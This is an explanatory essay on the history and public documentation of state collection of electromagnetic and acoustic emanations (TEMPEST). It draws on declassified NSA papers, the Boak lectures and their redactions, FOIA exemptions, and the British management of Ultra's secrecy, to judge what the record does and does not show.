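# How reliable is the public record on state collection of electromagnetic and acoustic emanations?

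## What emanation collection is and what a record of it has to show

Every electrical machine unintentionally gives off energy, such as radio noise, small changes in the current it draws, magnetic fields, sound and sometimes light. When the machine handles text or other data, part of that energy varies with the data, and someone with a receiver can sometimes reconstruct the data from it. Engineers call such signals compromising emanations. The official American definition, in NIST's *compromising emanations*, covers unintentional signals that would disclose the information a system handles if someone intercepted and analysed them. According to *Compromising Emanations*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security*, stealing information this way takes good conditions and a sophisticated, well-equipped eavesdropper.

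Emanation collection is the use of electromagnetic and acoustic emanations for espionage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has an interest in both preventing and conducting it, because the agency protects American communications (communications security, or COMSEC) and exploits those of other countries (signals intelligence, or SIGINT). NSA gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, which now also refers to the protection programme. Russian engineers use the abbreviation PEMIN, which Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST* translates roughly as unwanted electromagnetic radiation and interference.

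For most of its history, emanation collection concerned embassies and cipher rooms. It now also concerns companies that hold files a foreign state might want, such as the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and whoever copies them has the model. People who guard weights want to know what states can do today, but much of the public evidence is about what states did, or feared, decades ago.

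### The Bell Labs spikes

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy enciphered their main teletypewriter traffic with a device called the 131-B2 mixer, which Bell Telephone had sold them. A teletypewriter represents each character as five elements, each on or off. The mixer compared the five elements of a plain-text character with five elements of key and sent a 1 wherever the two differed and a 0 wherever they matched. If the letter A is 11000 and the key is 01101, the mixer sends 10101. If the key tape is random and the operators use it only once, an eavesdropper on the line learns nothing from 10101, because every letter could have produced it with some key.

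The weakness was in the relays, the magnetic switches inside the equipment. *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article in NSA's in-house journal, reports that a researcher at Bell's laboratory noticed by accident that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the mixer stepped. He looked at the spikes more closely and found that he could read the plain text of the message from them. Crypto Museum dates the discovery to 1943 and explains that the five relays representing a character did not move at the same instant, so an observer could pick out the elements separately and rebuild the character. An eavesdropper could therefore read the message without attacking the cipher, which was still sound.

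By 1955 engineers had tried to fix this by making all the relays move together, so that each character produced one spike instead of five. The size of the spike still varied with the character, and NSA reports that analysts could read it quickly. They could not have identified every character just by counting the relays that moved, since five relays allow 32 combinations but only six counts. Either the relays' signals differed in strength, or the analysts used their knowledge of the language to fill the gaps, or both.

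During the war, Bell told the Signal Corps, the army branch responsible for communications, what its researcher had seen. The officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and asked for proof. The Signal Corps had a cryptocenter on Varick Street in New York. Bell's engineers took up a position some 80 feet away, on the opposite side of the road, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had produced about 75 per cent of the plain text the centre had processed. According to NSA's writer, others have rarely matched that speed. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for NSA interns and other staff, Boak (1973) added that in some circumstances an interceptor could by then feed the signals straight into a teletypewriter and print the text as the target typed it.

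Within about six months, Bell Labs had found that the data escaped by three routes: radiation through space, conduction along wires, and magnetic fields. NSA found more routes when it began testing its other cipher machines in the 1950s. The distances below come from NSA's own accounts and apply to the equipment of that time.

| Route | What varies with the data | Reach | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
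| Radiation through space | Radio pulses from switches and relays | Half a mile or more in some cases | NSA |
| Conduction | Currents in nearby signal, power and telephone lines, or water pipes | A mile or more in some cases | NSA |
| Magnetic field | Fields that grow and collapse as each relay works | About 30 feet, even for strong fields | Boak |
| Power-line modulation | Supply voltage, which shifts with the number of cipher rotors in motion | No figure | NSA |
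| Sound | Noise of keys and moving parts | Usually the same room; hundreds of feet with a direct line and a directional microphone | NSA |
| Cipher-signal anomalies | Small irregularities in the enciphered transmission itself | In theory, as far as the transmission travels; NSA had no proven case | Boak |

The spread in that table matters when judging a claim about an attack. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording, while a signal line could carry readable text well beyond the building.

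### Listening, planting and illuminating

In passive emanation collection, the collector records the signals a machine gives off and extracts data from the recording. The collector has to be within reach of the signal, which in the cases above meant across a street, in the same room or somewhere along the same wire. An implant is a device hidden in the equipment or the building to capture data and send it out. Someone has to get to the target, or to the equipment before delivery, to place it, but the listener can then be as far away as the device's radio or wire will carry. In illumination, the collector aims radio energy at the equipment, or at a planted reflector, and reads the data from the signal that comes back. This requires a transmitter and a receiver within radio range. Intelligence services use the term "close access" for work that puts people or devices physically near the target.

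Signal power falls faster with distance when a collector illuminates a target than when it listens passively. In open space, the power of a passive signal falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of it. An illuminating beam spreads on the way to the target, and the reflection spreads again on the way back. The power returned from a small reflector therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth. The illuminator can partly compensate by transmitting more power, but the target might detect the beam. A passive listener cannot strengthen the signal this way, but it also sends out no beam to detect.

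In practice the categories overlap. NIST defines an implant as a device, or a modification of equipment, for unauthorised interception of "information-bearing emanations", so an implant can be a tool of emanation collection as well as an alternative to it. NSA's engineers found that ordinary microphones, probably planted in a cryptocenter to overhear conversation, picked up machine sounds clearly enough to be exploited. American staff had found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

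Boak played his students a recording of a related test. Someone placed the keyboard of a cipher machine, the KL-15, a few feet from a telephone handset at Fort Meade in Maryland, and engineers in Washington, about 25 miles away, recorded the sound from another handset. Each key had its own signature, and the sound survived the telephone system's encryption and decryption of the call. The microphone had to be close to the machine, but the collector could be miles away. If a report gives a single range for an acoustic attack, that range may be the distance from the machine to the microphone or to the collector. Similarly, a report that a building contained "a bug" doesn't establish whether the bug picked up speech, machine noise or data.

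### Possible, done, and possible now

Evidence about emanations may bear on whether an attack is physically possible, whether a state has carried it out, or whether a state could carry it out today against a particular target. Writers often confuse these questions, partly because of the vocabulary.

NIST's *vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines capability as the means to accomplish a mission and lists intent as a separate, related term. The confusion comes from "threat", because most of the definitions collected in NIST's *threat* cover any circumstance or event that could do harm, which would include a burst pipe as well as a spy. *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* (2006), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, defines a threat more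 strictly as a party with the capabilities and intentions to exploit a vulnerability. Its author complained that the trade press mostly wrote "threat" when it meant "vulnerability".

The stricter usage suits espionage better. The spikes from the 131-B2 were a vulnerability. A foreign service with receivers, analysts and a room nearby would have had a capability. A threat requires evidence that such a service was able and intended to exploit the spikes, or did so. NSA's own writers were looser. The 1972 article uses the phrase "discovering new TEMPEST threats" for effects that American engineers had found in American machines. These were laboratory results, so counting them would not measure Soviet activity.

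The engineers at Varick Street proved that a listener 80 feet away could recover most of an hour's traffic. They had the advantages of working for the company that had supplied the mixer, knowing which building to listen to, and sitting in a friendly city where nobody was hunting for them. The test does not show whether German or Japanese intelligence had ever tried this.

Evidence that a state has done it looks quite different and is usually messier. In 1962 an officer with a small American intelligence detachment in Japan was routinely inspecting the area within 200 feet of his cryptocenter. About a hundred feet away, across the street, was a hospital that the Japanese government controlled. Under the eaves of a carport there, he saw a carefully concealed antenna with wires running through the solid wall. He reported it, and counter-intelligence staff tried to watch the carport overnight,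 but by the next day the antenna had gone. On the hospital roof, among television antennas that all pointed towards Tokyo, one pointed at the cryptocenter. An innocent reason for all this is hard to think of. Still, the Americans recovered no receiver or recordings, and NSA's account names no operator and no message that anyone read. The incident is fair evidence that somebody was trying to collect emanations, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the attempt worked.

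For a present-day target, the answer is difficult because it depends on the particular machine and building. Boak warned that five copies of the same machine could radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and that one machine could change from day to day with the humidity or the wear on its contacts. Design matters even more. In late 1956 the Naval Research Laboratory produced a circuit that ran on one or two volts, where older equipment used 60 or 120. NSA put it into its tape mixers with some shielding and filtering, and parts whose signals an interceptor could in theory have exploited at half a mile became undetectable beyond 20 feet. But communications staff worried about reliability, and almost all of the next generation of equipment was installed without full suppression. An opponent's success against one site would therefore have been a poor guide to its chances against another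 with the same model of machine.

GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), an audit for the US Congress, found that the military services sometimes bought countermeasures without determining whether they needed them, and that services and contractors sometimes processed classified information without any TEMPEST evaluation. The Defense Department was spending an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the problem. Estimating the probability of an attack requires separate estimates of what physics allows, what the opponent can do and what the site gives off, and GAO found that the Pentagon sometimes lacked the last of these for its own premises.

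### How a secret of this kind becomes public

A fact about emanation collection becomes public only if someone notices the operation or the leak, writes it down, keeps the document, and later releases it. If any of these steps fails, the fact is missing from the public record, and outsiders can't tell which step failed.

Emanation collection is hard to notice because a passive receiver does not alter the target's equipment. Bell's researcher saw the spikes by accident, and the officer in Japan came across the antenna while walking round his building. Hidden devices leave an object to find, but Boak admitted that American inspectors had found things in their overseas buildings that a dozen previous inspections had missed. The service that runs the operation knows about it but has good reason to keep it secret.

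After Varick Street, the failure came at the next step. Bell built a modified mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it as too cumbersome, and commanders were warned to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. After the war, most of the people involved went home, and officials archived, dispersed and destroyed the files. Boak concluded that the government had plainly forgotten the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 while experimenting with the same mixer, when its staff read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. The wartime story survives in some detail partly because Bell Telephone had kept records and gave NSA some of them. Something similar happened with sound. In the late 1940s Ryon Page, an employee of an NSA predecessor, walked past a cryptocenter, heard the rotor machines clunking inside, and wondered what an enemy could learn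 from the noise. Colleagues assessed the question, concluded that the effect would be bad, and filed the assessments away. Several years passed before anyone studied the problem closely.

Release takes even longer. NSA approved part of its 1972 article for release in September 2007, 64 years after the discovery at Bell. The disclosure lag is the time between an event and its first public account. A member of the public requested Boak's lectures in December 2007, NSA released a version a year later, and an appeal to an interagency panel produced a fuller one in October 2015. That version still has redactions, which are passages officials strike out of a document they otherwise release. The panel upheld the classification of some passages, and NSA withheld others under a separate law.

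The public sources on emanations differ mainly in how they get past these steps. Declassified papers pass all of them with the government's consent. When a victim's inspectors find a device, their superiors decide whether to show it to anyone, and official histories of the find may come decades later. Retired officers who write memoirs and defectors who talk rely on memory and need no file. Leaked documents, which have come out in quantity since 2013, skip the decision to release. Academic researchers don't depend on the state, since they can demonstrate a vulnerability in a university laboratory and publish the experiment whether or not any service has used it. Protection rules are the most indirect source. Officials who have read the secret evidence write standards for shielding, distance and inspection, and outsiders who can see only the standards try to infer the evidence from them.

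## Why so much of the history is still classified

Declassified papers become public only when officials agree to release them or when an appeals panel or court forces the release. American and British law both give officials many grounds for refusing. Officials' motives for refusing are distinct from these legal grounds and affect how much an outsider can infer from a gap in the record.

### The American grounds for refusal

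In August 2013 NSA cited most of the American grounds for secrecy in a single letter. Mary Curry, a researcher at the National Security Archive in Washington, had asked for any radio traffic the agency intercepted around the September 1961 air crash in Northern Rhodesia that killed UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. The request did not concern emanations, but the same rules cover both subjects. NSA found three records, passed one to the agency that had written it, and withheld the other two in full as top secret. The National Security Archive (2013) attached the letter to its appeal.

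Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from an American agency, but the agency can withhold information that fits one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs classification. It automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years unless they fit one of nine further exemptions, numbered 25X1 to 25X9. NSA relied on the following grounds in the Hammarskjöld case.

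| Ground | What it protects | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25X1 | Human sources, relationships with foreign services, intelligence methods still in use | 50 years, longer for human sources |
| 25X3 | American cryptologic systems and activities | 50 years, with exceptions |
| 25X8 | Emergency plans and current weaknesses in systems | 50 years, with exceptions |
| Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 | NSA's organisation, functions, activities and staff | None |
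| 18 USC 798 | Classified information about ciphers and communications intelligence, which it is a crime to disclose | None while the information is classified |
| 50 USC 3024(i) | Intelligence sources and methods | None |

Section 6 is the broadest of these. Courts have generally required NSA to show only that the information concerns its activities, not that its release would do harm.

The Archive argued that the two records were more than 50 years old, and that the order protects records of that age only if they would reveal a human source or the design of a weapon of mass destruction. It also listed similar material that the government had already released, including a report on a Spanish-speaking pilot heard in Czechoslovakia in January 1961, eight months before the crash, so age was a poor guide to which intercepts the public could see. Two facts weakened the 50-year argument. The order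 also lets agency heads seek more exemptions in extraordinary cases, and NSA had relied on the statutes as well.

Officials also marked the missing passages in Boak's lectures on communications security with both 25X3 and section 6. If the government applies the order as Obama signed it, the 50-year limit reached the 1973 volume at the end of 2023 and will reach the 1981 volume at the end of 2031. But section 6 has no time limit, so NSA could keep withholding the passages even if it let the exemption under the order lapse.

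In the Hammarskjöld case NSA at least confirmed that it had the records. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that any exist. In the US this is called a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The reasoning behind it appears in the second volume of Boak's lectures, where he discussed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government published in 1977 for unclassified data. Boak said NSA was not breaking it. On whether NSA could, he said, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A "no" would reveal an upper limit on the agency's analytic power and a "yes" a lower one, and either would help opponents judge the safety of their own systems.

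If someone asks NSA whether it has ever used emanations to read a particular model of printer from across a street, "yes" would warn everyone who owns one, and "no" would reassure them. Refusing to answer protects the secret only if the agency also refuses when it has nothing to hide, so a refusal is very weak evidence that an operation took place.

### Britain, Russia and China

British departments must transfer their historical records to the National Archives after a fixed period, but the Public Records Act 1958 lets them withhold records with a minister's approval. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that came from or relates to the security bodies, including MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which do not have to answer requests themselves. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for current or former members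 of these services to disclose without authority anything about security or intelligence that they learned in the job, whether or not the disclosure does damage.

The best evidence of Soviet secrecy is NSA's difficulty in penetrating it. Boak wrote in 1981 that the agency was spending tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of hours of work trying to learn about Soviet communications security. After more than thirty years of research, it had found almost no unclassified Soviet statements on the subject and no unclassified Soviet documents on cryptography. He complained that America was losing this contest because it gave away the kind of information it was paying heavily to collect. The closest thing to an exception that NSA has described is a set of radio-interference standards that Moscow published in 1954. They were unusually strict about teletypewriters, which the Americans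 took as a possible clue.

Written time limits explain little of this difference. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets sets a general limit of 30 years, which a government commission can extend, and Chinese law normally sets the same maximum for top-secret material. Boak attributed Soviet silence to a closed society whose officials were already used to secrecy. Because of the difference, most of what outsiders know about Soviet collection comes from Americans and other victims, and most of what they know about protection comes from American engineers describing American machines.

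### What NSA thought secrecy achieved

Boak's second volume, written for newcomers to NSA, is unusually frank about the agency's case for secrecy. He thought that an official who wanted to classify something could argue only that secrecy made American communications safer or that it helped American signals intelligence. An official who wanted to declassify could argue that secrecy discouraged people from using the equipment, and often that it cost money. Boak believed that both sides usually had some merit and that both exaggerated. He wrote that NSA's classifiers had insisted on patent secrecy for trivial devices, while their opponents claimed that whole programmes would collapse unless the equipment was unclassified.

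To decide what should be classified, Boak imagined working for a hostile signals intelligence organisation and estimated what the information would be worth there. Such an organisation needs to know how a cipher machine works, who will use it, where, on which frequencies and when. It then has to move people and receivers into place, which can take years. Dull facts about budgets and delivery dates are therefore valuable, because they let an opponent start earlier. Boak thought that if NSA ever fielded a major system with complete surprise, the system might stay safe for some years even with a fatal flaw, but he added that NSA had never done so.

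This reasoning can keep a fact secret long after one opponent has learned it. By 1981 NSA had evidence that enemies had obtained about half the types of American cipher equipment then in use. It kept those types classified anyway, because it was worried about dozens of countries and a type lost to one of them was not lost to all. Boak also warned against declassifying information just because it had already appeared in scattered publications. He argued that hostile services do not read everything, and that an official release would gather the pieces and confirm that they were right.

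NSA followed this reasoning when outside researchers caught up with it. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. A British official had proposed the same idea five years earlier, and both governments had been studying it since. Boak reported that NSA still classified its own work on the idea as secret. A government therefore probably won't open its files on an emanation attack because a university laboratory has published the same attack.

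By then NSA was losing the near-monopoly on cryptography it had held in America until about 1970. Boak expected more openness and debate, but believed the agency could still identify and protect its "core secrets". He did not list them, but his ranking of NSA's worries about academic cryptography is a clue. The main worry was that good American mathematicians would teach foreign targets to protect their communications better. He thought it possible but less likely that these mathematicians would find a way to break American systems.

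Boak had some evidence that classification protected equipment. During a large exercise in Europe in 1974, counter-intelligence teams tried to get at least half an hour of unrestricted access to ordinary radios and to classified cipher equipment. The team working against the Army gained access to dozens of radios but only one NESTOR voice-cipher unit, which was on a jeep in a guarded motor pool during a night-time snowstorm. The team working against the Air Force posed as NSA technicians checking for TEMPEST faults. It got aboard aircraft at three bases in a row, and in one case staff handed over cipher equipment with the key still loaded. The results were mixed, and NSA had designed the test to prove a point about classification. The test shows that classification can make soldiers more careful with equipment in their charge, but it has no bearing on whether a forty-year-old report about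 that equipment should stay secret.

### Which explanation fits what is missing

People who defend secrecy about emanations often argue that published limits would reveal how sensitive the government's receivers are. The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. If a machine radiates power *P* equally in all directions, then in open space the power crossing each square metre at distance *d* is *P*/4π*d*². At 50 feet, or about 15 metres, the signal has spread over a sphere of roughly 2,900 square metres. Suppose a standard allowed a machine to radiate one billionth of a watt and promised that nobody could detect it beyond 50 feet. A reader could divide one number by the other and learn that the authors assumed receivers could not detect about a third of a trillionth of a watt per square metre. (The billionth of a watt is invented for the example.)

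In 1958 the military adopted a 50-foot limit, along with a test document containing curves against which engineers compared each machine's emissions. In principle, a reader could work backwards from such limits to what receivers could detect, but the answer may be misleading. Boak admitted in his first volume that the choice of 50 feet was somewhat arbitrary, because designers needed some figure to work against. An earlier rule had used 200 feet because that was about the most that most stations could manage. The limits therefore show what officials settled on, which could differ a good deal from what their best receivers could do. The released lectures give many distances but describe the curves without printing them, which is roughly what one would expect if details were withheld because they could reveal what receivers can detect.

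A second explanation is that governments exploit the same weakness abroad. Boak's first volume records that by the early 1960s American signals intelligence staff had become interested in collecting emanations themselves. More directly, his second volume reports that one of NSA's arguments against unclassified cipher equipment was that the countries it spied on might copy the American methods of suppressing TEMPEST signals. If this is the reason, the history would probably stay classified even after the American machines were retired, because foreign machines may still leak in the same way.

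When NSA released its 1972 article on TEMPEST, it left in the history of the old mixers and the basic methods of protecting them, but removed nearly everything under two headings, "Seismics" and "Flooding". These appear to be names for ways of getting signals out of a machine. The exemption codes do not show why NSA removed the material, because 25X3 covers both the ciphers the United States uses and the collection it carries out. NSA might be concealing its own methods, a weakness in equipment that was still in service, or both.

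The need to protect fragile sources explains another kind of gap in the public record. Boak observed that vulnerabilities were usually easy to find but threats were harder to prove. In Vietnam, American monitors repeatedly showed that anyone could listen to American radio conversations, but sceptics still doubted that the enemy was doing so. The proof came from captured documents, interrogations, intercepted messages and finally the capture of a complete enemy listening unit, with logs of thousands of American transmissions. Releasing such evidence can expose an informant or an intercept. Boak told his readers not to risk a good source just to warn users about a problem they couldn't fix, because a bare warning to stop using the telephone would work for about two weeks.

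The deletions in his second volume often fall where a source would appear. One sentence describes the Soviet effort to intercept telephone calls from the Washington embassy as the most valuable covert activity of its kind in the Soviet arsenal, but officials have struck out the words showing who made that judgement. The public record on emanations will therefore tend to cover which attacks were possible more fully than which were carried out. American engineers' tests of American machines can be released without exposing anyone, whereas proof that a foreign service carried out the same attack may depend on a person or an intercept that officials still want to protect.

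The telephone case also suggests that governments admit a threat when they need outside help to counter it. By 1966 NSA was fairly sure that the Soviets were intercepting microwave telephone links from their embassy, and it quietly had the most critical defence circuits moved to cable. The public learned of the problem about ten years later, near the end of the Ford administration, when Vice-President Rockefeller told a press conference that people who wanted to keep something private should stay off the telephone. By then NSA had decided to protect commercial telephone links on a large scale, which required the telephone companies' help. The Soviets were intercepting ordinary transmissions rather than emanations, but an agency that needs help from manufacturers or building owners has a similar reason to disclose a threat.

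Allies can also object to a release. Canada and Britain adopted the American TEMPEST policy in 1959, so some of the history is theirs. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004), a study of how the British government controlled the history of its intelligence services, describes a clear precedent. In March 1946 Colonel Wingate, of the London staff who ran wartime deception, got the Americans to agree to redraft Eisenhower's final report on the Normandy campaign so that it did not mention deception. The codes beside the gaps in Boak's lectures refer to cryptologic activities, not foreign relationships, so they do not show any allied objection. But an official needs only one valid ground for withholding a passage and may not list others.

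Embarrassment is a weaker explanation, at least in America. The released parts of Boak's second volume are full of embarrassing stories. When the military tested new voice-cipher equipment as an unclassified item, people lost whole units, showed it at an open convention with Soviet visitors present, and demonstrated it to boy scouts. In Vietnam the Americans lost 1,001 NESTOR units, and by the best estimates of 1970 they were using only about one in ten of those they had. The remaining deletions might hide worse, but officials who were mainly trying to save face would probably have cut these stories first.

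Another reason is delay. The cover of Boak's second volume carries an instruction to review its classification on 1 July 2001, but the volume stayed closed until the 2007 request. The National Archives lists the appeal over Boak's lectures as case 49 of 2009, so the appeal took about six years. Delay can explain why a file goes unopened for years, but not why someone read a paragraph and removed it.

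### Files that no longer exist

Some of the gaps exist because officials destroyed wartime files on emanations after 1945, rather than because of secrecy. The American government cannot declassify those files, even on appeal.

British officials planned some of the gaps in the public record. By the summer of 1944, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, the head of the Joint Intelligence Committee, was thinking about how to control the history of the war. According to Aldrich, he was worried about the German, Italian and Japanese papers turning up in abandoned embassies and headquarters. A historian who compared them with Allied records might notice that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to be relying on ordinary spies. Cavendish-Bentinck was not worried about British records, because staff would burn many of them and lock up others for decades.

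Communications staff also destroy material in emergencies. During the Iranian revolution, Americans at the main Army communications centre in Tehran piled their classified cipher material in a shed, covered it with about 300 incendiary devices, set them off and left. Observers miles away reported flames hundreds of feet high. Boak considered this the most successful use of incendiaries in the crisis.

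An outsider can get some idea of a gap's cause from its date. The American record for 1943 to 1951 is probably thin because of the lost files. From the mid-1950s, committees, test standards and annual budgets produced records in several offices, so gaps in that later period are more likely to be deliberate.

### Governments that write their own history

In Aldrich's account, the British government controlled the history by putting out its own version as well as by withholding documents. The best example is Ultra, the intelligence from breaking German ciphers such as Enigma. On 31 July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee told the Chiefs of Staff that it was imperative "NEVER" to disclose that this intelligence had existed. GCHQ wanted to protect its methods for use against future enemies. It also feared that Germans would use the news to claim they had not been fairly beaten.

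The committee expected historians to be hard to fool, so officials told selected historians about Ultra, had them sign a document about the need to hide it, and checked what they wrote. They also screened the memoirs of ministers and generals. Churchill wanted to print his wartime telegrams word for word, but GCHQ worried that the exact text might help the Russians break other messages sent in the same cipher. Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of SIS, explained the problem to Churchill over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was unimpressed but agreed to paraphrase them.

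The arrangement kept Ultra secret for longer than the people who made it thought possible. The public learned about it only in the early 1970s, and historians then had to rewrite much of the military history of the war. A book about Enigma had appeared in Polish in 1967, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1968 Donald McLachlan had to remove every reference to Ultra from his book on naval intelligence, which was published with asterisks in their place. Until the disclosure, readers had many detailed, sober histories of the war and no reason to suspect that something so large was missing.

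Aldrich found that insiders did more to break British secrecy than journalists or historians did. Officials then used official histories to make controlled concessions. They commissioned a history of the wartime sabotage service in France partly to counter the belief that Communists had organised most of the effective resistance in Europe. In the late 1960s they approved a large history of wartime intelligence, largely to repair a reputation that Soviet penetration had damaged, while the public was enjoying the memoirs of Kim Philby, the KGB's agent inside SIS. The resulting books were accurate and useful, but the government chose their subjects and timing.

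The argument has limits for emanations, because Aldrich studied codebreaking, deception and sabotage in one country. The release of the American papers on TEMPEST also went differently, since an outside panel made NSA release more of Boak's lectures than it wanted to. Even so, the Ultra case shows why an omission from an official history shouldn't be treated as evidence that nothing happened. Tens of thousands of people knew about Ultra and it stayed secret for nearly thirty years, whereas NSA and the American military services had about 250 people working on TEMPEST in 1981.

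## Declassified papers and what their redactions reveal

Much of the detail that the American government has published about emanation collection up to the early 1970s is in two declassified papers. "TEMPEST: A Signal Problem", a 1972 NSA article, was released in part in 2007. "TEMPEST", the tenth and last lecture in the first volume of Boak's history of communications security, was released with redactions in 2008 and more fully in 2015. The redactions differ among the three releases, so a reader who compares them can recover some of the missing words. The comparison also shows which subjects officials removed every time.

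### One text in two versions

Boak's lecture and the journal article are versions of one text, so a fact that appears in both has only one source. Each opens with the officer who found an antenna in Japan, and in each he "sauntered" past the carport and "moseyed" back to his headquarters. Both then raise the same series of questions about the devices found in the American embassy in Moscow. They tell the story of the Varick Street test in nearly the same sentences, including the remark that others had rarely matched the speed of Bell's engineers. NSA's release of the article names no author, but Boak gave his lectures in 1966, so he or a colleague probably condensed this one for the journal.

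The article therefore does not confirm the lecture. If Boak misread Bell Telephone's records, or remembered the 75 per cent figure wrongly, the article repeats his mistake. He had started out as a cryptanalyst and a designer of codes worked by hand, so he was retelling other people's engineering, and his uncertainty sometimes shows. He told his students that an antenna for picking up magnetic fields was usually some kind of loop, and added "I think". He put a question mark after November 1953, his date for the first American rule on radiation from cryptocenters. He was right to doubt it, because the rule came in a letter from the Armed Forces Security Agency, which NSA had replaced a year before that.

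The lecture itself is also hard to date. Boak's first volume is dated July 1973, but according to its introduction he prepared the lectures in 1966. In his second volume, Boak wrote that the first had hardly changed since then, apart from a brief update in 1972 that mainly concerned Vietnam. Yet the TEMPEST lecture refers to test standards of December 1970 and January 1971 and a military handbook dated 14 November 1972, so somebody had revised that too. When Boak describes something as current, he could mean any year from 1966 to 1973. For instance, he wrote that a Soviet intelligence trawler had been loitering for many months off Guam, where B-52 bombers operated, and wondered whether its crew were only recording ordinary radio traffic or were also exploiting emanations. A historian looking for the answer in naval records would first have to work out which year he meant.

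### Where the cuts fall

The table compares what a reader can see of seven passages in each release.

| Passage | Article, 2007 | Lecture, 2008 | Lecture, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices found in the Moscow embassy | Released | Withheld | Released, except one clause |
| Clause on intelligence activities at the embassy | Released | Withheld | Withheld |
| Cities where inspectors found usable microphones | Released | Withheld | Withheld |
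| "Seismics" and "Flooding" | Headings only | Neither word appears | Neither word appears |
| Anomalies in the cipher signal | Heading only | Released | Released |
| Flexowriter tests | Not in the released part | Released | Released |
| Moscow as a site of the first shielded rooms | Not in the released part | Place withheld | Released |

In the lecture, the sentence about microphones that could pick up cipher machines breaks off before naming the places where inspectors found them. The same sentence in NSA's article ends "in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and, of course, Moscow". In 2015, officials therefore withheld names that NSA had published eight years earlier. Whoever reviewed the lecture probably did not check the article, though officials may instead have decided that the earlier release was a mistake.

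The missing clause about the Moscow embassy is just as easy to restore. Boak wrote that most people were worried about overheard conversations and the resulting compromise of American diplomatic plans, followed by a short gap that the article fills with "intelligence activities associated with the embassy". Those words don't concern emanations, and officials apparently cut them to avoid admitting that American intelligence staff worked from the embassy. Some of the other 2008 cuts look similar. Reviewers removed certain place and agency names, including Moscow from a sentence about where the government had installed its first shielded rooms, and marked some of the gaps "OGA" ("other government agency"). The 2015 release restored Moscow and showed that the embassy had two such rooms, one for the State Department's code clerks and one for the military attachés.

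By contrast, NSA released only the heading of the article's "Anomalies" section in 2007, then released more than 300 words on the same subject in Boak's lecture fifteen months later. The withheld section may have gone further than the lecture, perhaps by giving examples, but elsewhere the article mostly shortens what Boak had written.

One agency reviewed nearly the same text twice within fifteen months. It first released the Moscow finds and withheld the anomalies, then did the reverse. A single redaction is therefore weak evidence that the hidden text is still sensitive. It shows that one reviewer, working from one copy, thought a rule applied.

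Cryptosmith's *NSA re-releases Boak's Lectures*, a blog post on the 2015 version, briefly makes the same comparison. Much of the TEMPEST material that NSA redacted in 2008 had already come out through the article, and the more striking gains were in sections that the 2008 release omitted completely. NSA had blanked the pages on "Flops" and on the strengths and weaknesses of American systems. From the first lecture it had removed Boak's statements that Soviet signals intelligence employed more people than the American and British efforts combined, and that ALLEGRO, the last American cipher to work by shuffling the letters of a message, collapsed as soon as analysts had a reasonable amount of real traffic to attack. But it left the TEMPEST lecture mostly intact. By 2008 NSA was evidently more relaxed about the early history of emanations than about frank assessments of its ciphers and opponents,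 which makes the few emanation subjects it never released more interesting.

### The two missing phenomena

At the end of the lecture, Boak told his students they had discussed eight phenomena. A reader of the 2015 release can find six: radiation through space, conduction along wires, magnetic fields, changes in power line voltage, sound, and anomalies in the cipher signal. The other two must have been in passages that officials still withhold.

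Boak called sound the fifth phenomenon and anomalies the last, which leaves room for two between them. The headings in NSA's article suggest what they were. The article covers the later discoveries under "Acoustics", "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies", in that order. Going by the ordinary meanings of the words, "seismics" would cover vibration that passes from a machine into the floor or the ground, and "flooding" sounds like illumination.

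This is an inference, and Boak may have counted differently. If he treated the two causes of anomalies he described as separate phenomena, and separated conduction along power lines from conduction along signal lines, the six readable items would become eight and nothing would be missing. But he wrote about anomalies as one phenomenon and introduced Bell's conducted signals as one too. The alternative count would also make the match between his numbering and the order of the article's headings an odd coincidence. The inference is probably right, but it gives an outsider only two words, which do not show how far away either technique worked, which machines it worked on, or whether anybody had used it outside a test.

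Two photograph captions survive in the otherwise empty space between "Flooding" and "Anomalies". One identifies the KL-7, an electromechanical cipher machine that the United States and its allies had long used. The other identifies the KL-7A as a modified version, and officials have cut the rest of that caption. A natural reading is that American testers found they could extract information from the KL-7 by flooding it, and that engineers then changed the design. However, editors often place photographs a page or two away from the text they illustrate, so the captions might belong to the passage on sound or on seismics.

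In the margins, NSA cited 18 USC 798, the law on disclosing cipher secrets, on the page with "Flooding" and the first caption, but not beside "Seismics" or "Anomalies". That fits a flaw in the KL-7 as well as it fits an American technique for use against foreign machines, so the legal codes do not settle the question either.

According to the appeals panel's decision chart, the panel upheld some secrecy in the first volume of Boak's lectures under exemption 25X1, on intelligence sources and methods, as well as under 25X3. For the second volume it relied on 25X3 alone. Something still missing from the first volume must therefore fall under 25X1, but the chart does not show where in the volume's ten lectures it was.

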